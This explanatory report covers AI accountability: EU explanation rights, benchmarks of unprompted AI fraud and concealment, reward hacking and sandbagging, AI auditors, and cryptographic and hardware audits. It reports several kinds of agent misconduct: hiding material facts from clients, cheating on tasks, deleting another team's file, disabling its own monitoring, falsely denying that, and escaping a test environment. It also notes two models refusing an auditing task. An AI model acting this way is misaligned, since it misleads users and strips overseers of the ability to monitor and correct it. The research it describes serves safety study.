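European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling, a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Publishing an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

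The questions before the court concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. That provision entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. Popoola and Sheppard place this right in Article 22 instead.

Such a right is useful even if customers can't verify how the model works. A customer who learns that a credit assessor counted a missed payment against her can check whether she missed it. Someone who learns that $5,000 less debt would have led to approval can pay off that amount and reapply. If the bank refuses again with nothing else changed, the applicant has evidence that the explanation was wrong or the bank has changed its model.

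A customer can't tell from one explanation whether a company treats groups equally or gives everyone an honest account. The ruling may help indirectly, because a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This gives the regulator or court access that customers lack, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend. But its task is to weigh secrecy against the customer's rights, and testing whether the explanation is true would take additional work and technical skill.

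The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation for people significantly affected by decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. The Act's main requirements for these systems in areas such as employment and essential services have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). According to Agent Liability EU's guide to the right, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system to make a decision, not on the company that built it. A lender that buys its credit model from another company could therefore unknowingly give customers a false explanation, unless its contract lets it test what the supplier says.

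## Do AI systems deceive without being told to?

A company can also mislead people unknowingly when it gives work to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as sending emails and updating records. Suppose an employee asks an agent to reassure a nervous client, and the agent leaves a regulatory investigation out of its message because mentioning it wouldn't be reassuring. The company profits from the client's false picture of it, although nobody there planned a fraud.

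Threat models for malicious use assume an adversary with a goal, but there is no such adversary when an AI system deceives without being told to. That weakens the usual defences. A higher penalty deters a forger who weighs it against the gain, but not an employee who never thought of deceiving anyone. Filters for harmful requests don't help either, because nobody has made one. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how far 14 language models would help people commit fraud, 88.5 per cent of the replies scored low on how readily someone could act on them. The tests didn't cover agents that hide facts unasked.

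### What FraudBench found

*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested language models on 159 scenarios based on American court cases and validated by legal experts. Each scenario gives the model a chance to misrepresent or conceal a material fact (one that could affect the other party's decision), but does not explicitly tell it to. In one, the model can call product tests "independent" when the company paid for them. In another, it can hide an unfavourable regulatory investigation from clients.

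Each scenario has three versions with different levels of autonomy, which makes 477 tasks. Twenty models produced more than 300,000 outputs across 25 experimental conditions. An output counted as fraudulent if it recommended, assisted or carried out misrepresentation or concealment. The table gives the overall fraud rates without added pressure on the model.

| Form of the task | What the model does | Fraud rate |
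|---|---|---|
| Advising | Tells the user what to do | 3.0% |
| Drafting | Writes a message for the user to send | 14.7% |
| Acting | Acts directly on the user's behalf | 21.4% |

Fraud was about seven times as common when models acted as when they advised. This may be partly because a user who asks what to tell a client raises the question of disclosure, while an agent writing to the client can leave the relevant fact out. The rate is also highest where users have the least chance to step in, since they read advice and usually read drafts but may never see what an agent sent.

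Fraud rates ranged from almost zero to more than 40 per cent across models. Ignorance of the law can't explain all of the fraud, since models sometimes went ahead after identifying the legal risk.

They also concealed facts more often than they misrepresented them. Concealment is harder for users to notice, because a client who has never heard of an investigation has no reason to ask about it, while a customer who reads that tests were "independent" can ask who paid for them. It is also harder to score, because every message leaves most things out. *AgentDecept* (2026), another test of AI agents, counts silence as concealment only if the agent demonstrably knew a material fact and its reply would reasonably leave the user with a false understanding.

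Instructions had a large effect. A prompt to obey the law reduced fraud rates, while prompts to maximise profits or to act more independently increased them. A company can easily tell its system to obey the law, but one that cares only about sales is more likely to tell it to maximise profits. It can then benefit from fraud while truthfully saying that it never asked for any. This makes it harder to distinguish malicious use from a system misbehaving by itself.

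Kolt also ran a preregistered human baseline, in which 996 people supplied 2,957 annotations. Judging what happens when a company replaces staff with agents requires a comparison with people. As a hypothetical example, an agent that hides facts 21.4 per cent of the time would reduce fraud if salespeople hid the same facts 30 per cent of the time, but would more than double it if they hid them 10 per cent of the time. The real human rates are hard to measure because people in a study neither earn the commission nor risk prosecution.

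### How far do such tests predict real behaviour?

Every FraudBench scenario contains an opportunity for fraud, unlike most real work. If a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and one task in 100 offers a chance to profit by hiding a material fact, a fraud rate of 21.4 per cent would produce 214 frauds. If only one task in 10,000 does, the same rate would produce about two. The benchmark includes no estimate of how often these opportunities arise. It also draws on disputes serious enough to reach a court, so it may be a poor guide to small omissions in ordinary sales.

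Anthropic gives similar warnings about its own searches for misconduct. Its researchers look for failures and often tailor a scenario to the model they are testing, so one model may look better than another only because nobody found the version that would make it fail. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

Deception rates can also change with the circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models in 28 professional scenarios, with and without inducements to deceive. Inducements increased deception in every model and every type of task, and by 55.73 per cent in long interactions, where it was most common. Some models that rarely deceived without inducements became much more deceptive with them, enough to reverse the rankings. A company whose agents will work to sales targets could therefore choose the wrong model if it picks the one that was most honest in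 a neutral test.

Some scenarios leave out the facts that would make a response deceptive. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI misconduct, examined an earlier test called DeceptionBench and found that 27 of its 150 scenarios had at least one version with this flaw. In one, a client has a certificate for a $50,000 charitable donation and wants the model to present it to the tax authority. Nothing in the prompt states that the donation never happened, so a model that presents the certificate may be acting honestly. This problem is less likely in FraudBench because it uses court cases and legal experts.

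Despite these weaknesses, tests with quite different designs have found unprompted deception. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gave 19 current models 41 workplace tasks, three times each. In one task, an employee asks the agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The software rejects the note, so the agent should report that the update failed. All 19 models made a false claim in at least one of their 123 runs. The four best models broke the rules in 22 to 24 per cent of the runs they answered, although these violations include other kinds of misconduct.

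*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more extreme situation, in which an agent working for a company can suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. Most of the 16 models explicitly chose to suppress it for the company's profit, while some behaved properly. The scenario was simulated and built to elicit this behaviour, so the result is good evidence that models can do this, but not of how often they would.

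### Agents that cheat on their tasks

An agent can mislead the person who set its task much as it misleads a customer. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that if the task is a test of ability, the model may appear to have a capability it lacks. AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In July 2026, all five leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

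The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. The table's rates for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

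| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave.

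Not all of this cheating is deception. Gray Swan also counts agents as cheating when they cross a boundary they should respect or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion harmed the other team whether or not it deceived anyone. The missing report is closer to concealment, because whoever set the task could assume all had gone well.

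The low rates at the top of the table also depend on the tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Fable 5, an earlier Claude model, cheated in 22 per cent of its finished runs, and Opus 4.8 cheated in 60 per cent. An agent that rarely cheats when honest work succeeds may still cheat when honest work can't succeed, which is also when its user most needs an accurate report.

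NIST, the American standards institute, expects cheating to become a larger threat to evaluations if more capable models get better at finding new ways to do it. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the further worry that small-scale cheating is a sign of what a model will do when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 that gives this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

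### The false denial at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other incident, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

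Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly and had no further aim. It said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

Over-persistence explains why the agent removed the monitor better than it explains why the agent denied doing so. Removing the monitor helped the agent match the reference version, but that change was already in place when it reported to the user. The published account is consistent with three explanations for the denial. The agent may have lost track of its earlier actions and denied the removal by mistake, produced the report that a finished job normally gets, or said what would make the user accept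 the work.

A single incident like this would matter less if people could easily check what agents do. But in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### How reliable are AI auditors?

Agents also produce far more text than people can read. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To investigate, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and about 1.2 million file fragments. Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR used AI systems for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000.

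According to Hall and Thompson (2026) in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, METR's investigators warned that the AI analysts they used in this method were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught. One analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators also had no protection against deceptive analysts.

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled for misconduct. They gave the transcripts to five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task.

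How much an auditor catches depends on how readily it flags transcripts, so Hall and Thompson compared the models at the point where they wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent ones. At that point, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one clear case, OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with the scoring of its own work, and every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was cheating.

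As with fake receipts, false alarms outnumber real cases when misconduct is rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, such an auditor would flag 80 of them and miss 20, but also flag 495 innocent ones. Making the auditor more sensitive would catch some of the 20 it missed, but it would also flag more innocent transcripts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where catching nearly every case is essential, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works because an auditor with known error rates makes a predictable number of mistakes:

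share with misconduct = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of all transcripts. Subtracting the 5 per cent false-alarm rate leaves 0.75, and dividing by 75 (the catch rate of 80 minus 5) gives the true rate of 1 per cent. But when misconduct is this rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor actually flags 6 per cent of innocent transcripts and the investigator still assumes 5, the estimate rises to 2.3 per cent. Anyone using this method on a new kind of task would first need people to read many innocent transcripts from that task to measure its false-alarm rate.

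The catch rates may also be too high. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, and the researchers then edited the instructions out of the recorded reasoning. A model that hides its abilities without instructions may leave different traces. The human labels are another limitation, because misconduct that an auditor spots but the reviewers missed counts as a false alarm.

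Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model judges other models from the same company too leniently. The answer affects how much adding more auditors would help. Two auditors that each miss 20 per cent of cases would together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they missed the same cases.

### Strategic deception or over-persistence?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the false claims in these tests and incidents. On one reading, models deceive strategically, choosing a false statement because of its effect on the listener. On the other, training has made them so intent on completing tasks that they ignore obstacles and report success out of habit. The two can overlap, since an agent could choose a lie because it helps complete the task. CICERO's false promises in *Diplomacy*, for example, served its trained goal of winning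 the game. The readings differ on whether the model makes the false statement because of what it would achieve.

*The Memory Trap* offers some evidence that agents cheat out of habit. Agents received stored notes from earlier, harmless sessions and then attempted the impossible programming tasks. Among runs that finished, the cheating rate rose from 60 to 95 per cent for Opus 4.8, from 30 to 49 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 22 to 34 per cent for Fable 5, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 60 per cent. The notes did not make cheating more useful, so an agent cheating for purely strategic reasons should have ignored them, unless they led it to think nobody was checking.

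FraudBench and Rivasseau's experiment are harder to explain as habit alone, because agents recognised a legal risk and went ahead, and the models that suppressed evidence stated their choice openly. Still, a model can write out a plan because the scenario resembles a story in which a character would do so. A conflict between duties can also produce a false claim. *Trilemma* (2026) places agents in a fictional company where they have to choose between making a false claim, disclosing private information and leaving a task unfinished, so an agent that lies may be doing so to protect private information.

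Before testing whether a model deceives strategically, an evaluator has to rule out error by showing that the model knew the truth. The refund and debt-collection cases in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* do part of this, because written rules determine what is true. The paper also compares agents that have only an incentive to deceive with agents instructed to deceive.

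The next step would be to change one circumstance at a time and repeat the task many times. The two readings predict different results for an agent that removes a monitor and denies it.

| Change | If the agent is deceiving strategically | If the agent is over-persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the monitor no longer helps with the task | It may still remove the monitor | It leaves the monitor alone |
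| The agent learns that someone will check its report | False denials become rarer | False denials continue at about the same rate |
| The user clearly forbids any change to the monitor | It obeys mainly when someone is watching | It obeys |

Suppose an agent falsely denies the change in 30 of 500 runs when nobody will check its report, and in 28 of 500 when somebody will. The prospect of a check makes almost no difference, which is evidence against the denials being strategic. If the agent instead falsely denies the change in only 3 of 500 runs when somebody will check, habit is a poor explanation. Such a test could still mislead if the agent recognised it as a test, so the most useful version would start from the records of a real incident. OpenAI has those records, and outside assessors working inside the company could repeat the test.

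What a company should do depends on whether an agent is over-persistent or deceives strategically. Clearer limits on an agent's authority ought to help with over-persistence, because both of OpenAI's agents misread ordinary instructions as permission. An agent that deceives strategically could follow those limits only when it expects someone to check, so its provider would need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports.

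## What can cryptographic proofs and secure hardware establish?

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The auditor doesn't have to take the company's answers on trust or inspect the model itself, which would expose trade secrets. The company can always prove a true statement but has almost no chance of convincing the auditor of a false one.

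A cryptographic proof can only establish a statement about a calculation, such as "this model approved the two groups at rates within 7 percentage points of each other on these applications". How useful the proof is therefore depends on which model, applications and measure of fairness it covers.

### A fairness audit, step by step

Take the earlier example of the bank whose approval rates for two groups differ by 8 points where the auditor allows 7. A zero-knowledge audit of the bank has four steps:

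1. *Commit.* The bank calculates a short code from its model's weights and a random number, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the weights from this commitment, and the bank can't later find a different model that matches it.
2. *Fix the test.* The auditor draws 400 applications at random and sends them to the bank.
3. *Prove.* The bank runs its model on all 400 and counts the approvals in each group. It then produces a proof that the committed model made these decisions and that the gap is no more than 7 points.
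4. *Verify.* The auditor checks the proof and learns only that the model passed.

The bank can't complete the third step, because its gap is 8 points. In an ordinary audit it could pass by changing two answers, but here every answer has to follow from the committed weights, so changing one would make the proof fail.

Proof systems turn a calculation into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works for division, which these systems can't do directly. To prove that 104 approvals out of 200 make 52 per cent, the bank proves that 100 × 104 = 52 × 200 + 0 and that the remainder, 0, is smaller than 200, while keeping the 104 and the 52 secret. The system then combines all the equations into polynomials. If the bank gets any step wrong, its polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials have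 the same value at relatively few points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the error.

### Why must the bank commit first?

The proof covers only the applications in the test, so the bank must not know them when it chooses its model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a provider who knows the test data in advance can, without breaking the cryptography, obtain a valid certificate for a model that is over 99 per cent accurate in the audit and under 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because they allowed audits on public datasets.

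Their remedy is to commit, sample and prove, in that order. They also calculated how many questions an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and, to allow for chance, passes any model that gets no more than *t* + *δ* of *n* questions wrong. A model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2*δ* then passes with a probability of at most

2*e*^(−2*nδ*²)

With 10,000 questions and a *δ* of 2 points, this probability is less than one in 1,000. If the limit is 5 per cent, the auditor can be confident that a model that passes has a true error rate of at most 9 per cent. With 400 questions, *δ* would have to be almost 10 points for the same confidence, and the auditor could rule out only error rates above about 25 per cent.

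The provider sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor can't safely use them again. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors need a continuous supply of fresh data, which may be harder to arrange than the cryptography.

### What can a company prove about fairness?

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of the main systems, certifies how a company trained its model. It combines an algorithm for training decision trees, which limits how much each test in the tree can reveal about a person's group, with a proof that the company followed the algorithm. This shows that the procedure was fair on the company's own training data, but the tree may still treat customers unfairly if those data don't resemble them. The scheme is also one of the six that Luck and colleagues found vulnerable.

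*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each customer a personal certificate. It states a distance within which the customer's other details could vary without the decision ever depending on a sensitive attribute, such as whether the customer is a foreign worker. A larger distance means a fairer decision. The certificate shows whether the model treats similar people alike, but doesn't compare approval rates between groups. A bank that used postcodes as a proxy for race could still issue good certificates, because the method would treat the postcode as an ordinary detail.

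*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures fairness on the decisions that customers actually receive. Each customer sends the auditor a code that is calculated from their application and the bank's decision but reveals neither. Later, the bank proves that the gap between groups across all recorded decisions is within the tolerance. The auditor also picks *ν* decisions at random from each group, and for each one the bank must prove that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's code.

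If the bank has shifted the gap by *ε*, the approval rate of at least one group must be wrong by *ε*/2 or more. At least that share of the group's records must then be false, so the chance of catching the bank is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*

If the bank tried to hide one percentage point, its chance of passing 3,800 checks in each group would be about five in a billion. About 600 checks per group would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. These numbers stay the same whether the bank has ten thousand customers or ten million.

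The method assumes that the bank can't invent customers, that customers describe themselves truthfully and that nobody colludes. Customers, or software acting for them, also have to send in their codes.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap in how a model treats two groups, without using individual test cases. It uses the model's weights and summary statistics about the groups, such as the difference in their average incomes. The weights determine how much the model could magnify such differences. The limit holds for any set of applicants who fit the statistics, which the auditor might take from a census. Because the result is only an upper limit, a model with a small real gap might still get a poor score.

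| System | Source | Models tested | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Shamsabadi and colleagues | Decision trees | Under 2 minutes |
| FairProof | Yadav and colleagues | Neural networks with two tiny hidden layers | About 70 seconds per customer on German credit data |
| OATH | Franzese and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 83 minutes for 7,600 checked decisions |
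| FairZK | Zhang and colleagues | Neural networks with up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for the largest |

These times are only a rough guide, because the researchers used different computers and the systems prove different things. OATH's proving time rises steeply with the size of the model. Franzese and colleagues estimate that an efficient existing method needs around nine minutes to prove one decision by ResNet-101, a large image classifier. At that speed, a single machine would take about 47 days to do 7,600 checks. The customer still waits only about a quarter of a second, because the slow proving happens later.

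All of these systems hide the weights, but some leak other information. For example, an auditor using OATH learns how many customers belong to each group, and a FairProof certificate reveals how much of the model's structure the search had to cover.

### Proofs about training

A regulator may also want to know what a model was trained on, for instance whether the data included copyrighted pictures. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit to answer such questions. The developer commits to its training data and finished model, and proves that training on those data produced that model. Anyone can then request a calculation on the committed data or model, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

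Training takes far more computation than answering a question. It also runs for a long time and often involves randomness, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). For an image classifier, ZkAudit took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds to prove the training update from a single picture, depending on arithmetic precision. Checking each proof took about a hundredth of a second. Proving a whole training run cost as little as $282 in computing for a model within one percentage point of normal accuracy.

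The audits themselves were cheaper. Testing whether a film recommendation system had ranked an item unfairly low cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced a demographic disparity audit at $108, but they ran it on about 1,000 photographs of flowers. The computing cost doesn't depend on what the pictures show, so this is a fair test of it, but nobody has yet used the system to find out whether a model treats people equally.

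Later work covers other kinds of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends these proofs to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers further training that adapts a language model to a task. Its proof fails if the developer uses data that a declared policy doesn't allow, skips an update or changes the training settings. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces certificates about the outcome of training for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to a model takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest. Proving its response to a 512-token challenge takes another 131 seconds. This is much faster than proving every step of training, but it establishes less about how the developer trained the model.

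Developers choose the data used in proofs of training, and better timing can't fix this weakness. ZkAudit doesn't protect against tampering with the data before the developer commits to them. Luck and colleagues found a similar problem with certificates that a model protects the privacy of people in its training data. They suggest that each person could digitally sign their own record, but leave open how to do this efficiently.

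### How fast are proofs for language models?

Proofs for language models became much faster in 2026. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. On the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second by this measure, or about 0.02 seconds per token for the whole model. zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter per token.

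Part of the gain comes from a newer graphics processor. Sable also isn't yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs could reveal something about the model. A rival system, FlashProve, hides the model and is about as fast per active parameter on a larger model. Its successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is designed for replies from commercial services, and its developers tested the checking software on an ordinary Apple M1 processor.

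Without such specialised methods and hardware, proofs are slow even for old models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took almost nine minutes for 16 tokens on conventional processors.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token. In the two systems that report a comparison, proving an answer takes about ten to a thousand times as long as producing it. For an audit of 10,000 questions at 100 tokens each, one machine would need between about six hours and ten days. An auditor could accept that delay, but a customer probably would not accept waiting between ten seconds and seven and a half minutes for the proof of each 500-token reply. For occasional audits, the newer results supersede the April 2026 judgement in *Making AI-Assisted Grant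 Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters are "computationally prohibitive".

Proving only part of the work takes less computation. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation before it knows which parts the auditor will check. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method of this kind that commits to the record in 5.8 milliseconds, but it sends about 3.4 megabytes of data, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and that data includes some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves randomly chosen layers and has been run on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only once.

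Sampling also weakens the guarantee for any one answer. If a provider falsified one layer of an 80-layer model, an auditor who checked eight layers at random would have only a 10 per cent chance of noticing. If the provider did this in 22 answers, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 90 per cent. Sampling is therefore better at detecting repeated cheating than a single false answer.

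### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area, where the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. In remote attestation, the chip calculates a digest of the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing that digest with a key that only the chip holds. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the digest with that of the software both sides agreed on.

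*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* describes how this works for safety tests. The model and the test run inside the protected area, and outsiders can confirm which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. They don't have to trust the auditor's staff or computers. The paper proposes the same method for funding bodies that use AI to assess grant proposals, so that an unsuccessful applicant or an appeal board could check which system made the assessment.

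The chip runs the model directly, so nobody has to turn the calculation into equations. But the guarantee depends on the manufacturer. If someone stole the manufacturer's keys, or the chip had a flaw that let its owner interfere, a false signed statement could still look valid. Godinot and colleagues add that the need for particular hardware limits where regulators can use this method. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only the cryptography and want evidence they can check again later. It recommends secure hardware where the parties trust the manufacturer, and sampling for a constant stream of decisions.

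A signed statement identifies the software but isn't evidence of its quality. If the agreed test contains a mistake, the chip will sign the mistaken result.

### Do customers get the audited model?

A commitment made for an audit doesn't force the bank to use the same model the next day. The strictest remedy is to give every customer a proof, or a statement signed by a chip, that the committed model made their decision. OATH's random checks give nearly as much assurance with less computation, but they need the bank's cooperation.

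An auditor without that cooperation can compare the answers from the audit with those customers get. This is easy for a loan model that always gives the same answer to the same application. If the customers' version differs on 2 per cent of applications, an auditor who compares 149 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one difference.

Language models are harder to compare because their answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to compare how often they give each answer. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question in 60 per cent of 500 attempts and the public version does so in 52 per cent of 500. Two identical models would differ by at least that much only about one time in 100. With 100 attempts each, they would do so about one time in four, so the same difference would tell the auditor little. The auditor also has to allow for the number of questions,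 because identical models tested on 20 questions have almost a one-in-five chance of showing a one-in-100 difference on at least one of them.

Such a test can show that two systems differ, but matching answers can't prove that the systems are the same. Proving that requires checking a commitment against customers' own answers, and the proof covers only the answers checked.

### What a valid proof leaves open

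A proof can be correct even when the data are misleading, so a provider could give an auditor a valid proof of a wrong figure. Biswas and colleagues show how large the error can be in an experiment on toxic comments, where the true gap between two religious groups was about 23 points. When 20 honest auditors had similar mixes of comments, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates spanned 14 points. When the mixes were very different, that range grew to 181 points out of a possible 200, and many auditors found a bias in the opposite direction.

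| Doubt about the audit | What can settle it | What the auditor still has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changed its answers | A zero-knowledge proof, or a run on attested hardware | For hardware, the manufacturer |
| The provider fitted its model to the test | A commitment made before the auditor draws fresh data | A test that stayed secret until then |
| Customers get a different model | Proofs or attestation for customers' answers, or random checks of them | Customers or their software taking part |
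| The provider departed from its declared training | A proof of training | Honest training data |
| The test doesn't resemble real use | A fairness proof over real decisions | Genuine customers and truthful applications |
| The measure of fairness is the wrong one | No proof or chip | The judgement of whoever sets the standard |

The choice of fairness measure matters because a company can honestly prove that it meets a poor one. A bank that approved loans by lottery could prove that it had almost no demographic parity gap over many applications, regardless of how many borrowers failed to repay. Some of these systems can also prove equalized odds, which compares how often a model is right and wrong about each group. An insurer that wrongly refused most valid claims could still satisfy equalized odds if its error rates were the same for men and women.

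## What would an audit need to rule out deception by the company?

A cryptographic proof can show that a company ran a particular calculation, but it can't check other claims, such as that the company tests every model before its own staff use it. To check those, an auditor needs access to the company's people, records and computers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes how much access would be enough. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits, not companies, by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. An audit at a high level could therefore still find that a company is unsafe.

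| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Ready (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside; the system's written reasoning; statements by staff | Tests for dangerous abilities; reviews documents; interviews key staff | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to important systems; samples of training logs; records of computing, incidents and decisions | Repeats some of the company's own tests; interviews staff in several departments; checks that customers get the audited model | Early to mid-2026 |
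| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full logs; internal messages about safety | Monitors training and use continuously; reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; any site or employee at short notice | Inspects chips; visits unannounced; uses several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

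The dates for the two upper levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

Each level supports a different kind of conclusion. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company's own test results were reproducible and that staff had followed the release procedure for one product. At AAL-3, the auditor could state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The standard for AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need AAL-4 audits to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

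### Why are errors easier to find than fraud?

A company that doesn't know about a mistake has no reason to remove it from the material it gives an auditor. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The evidence included a survey about how people used the model, and METR found that the survey's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

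A company committing fraud chooses what the auditor sees. Suppose a company has done 50 training runs and skipped a required safety check in five of them. An auditor who examines ten at random has about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. If the company leaves those five off the list of runs it gives the auditor, the chance is zero, even if the auditor examines all 45 of the others.

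At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice. But they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect audits at these levels to catch some errors but be less likely to catch fraud.

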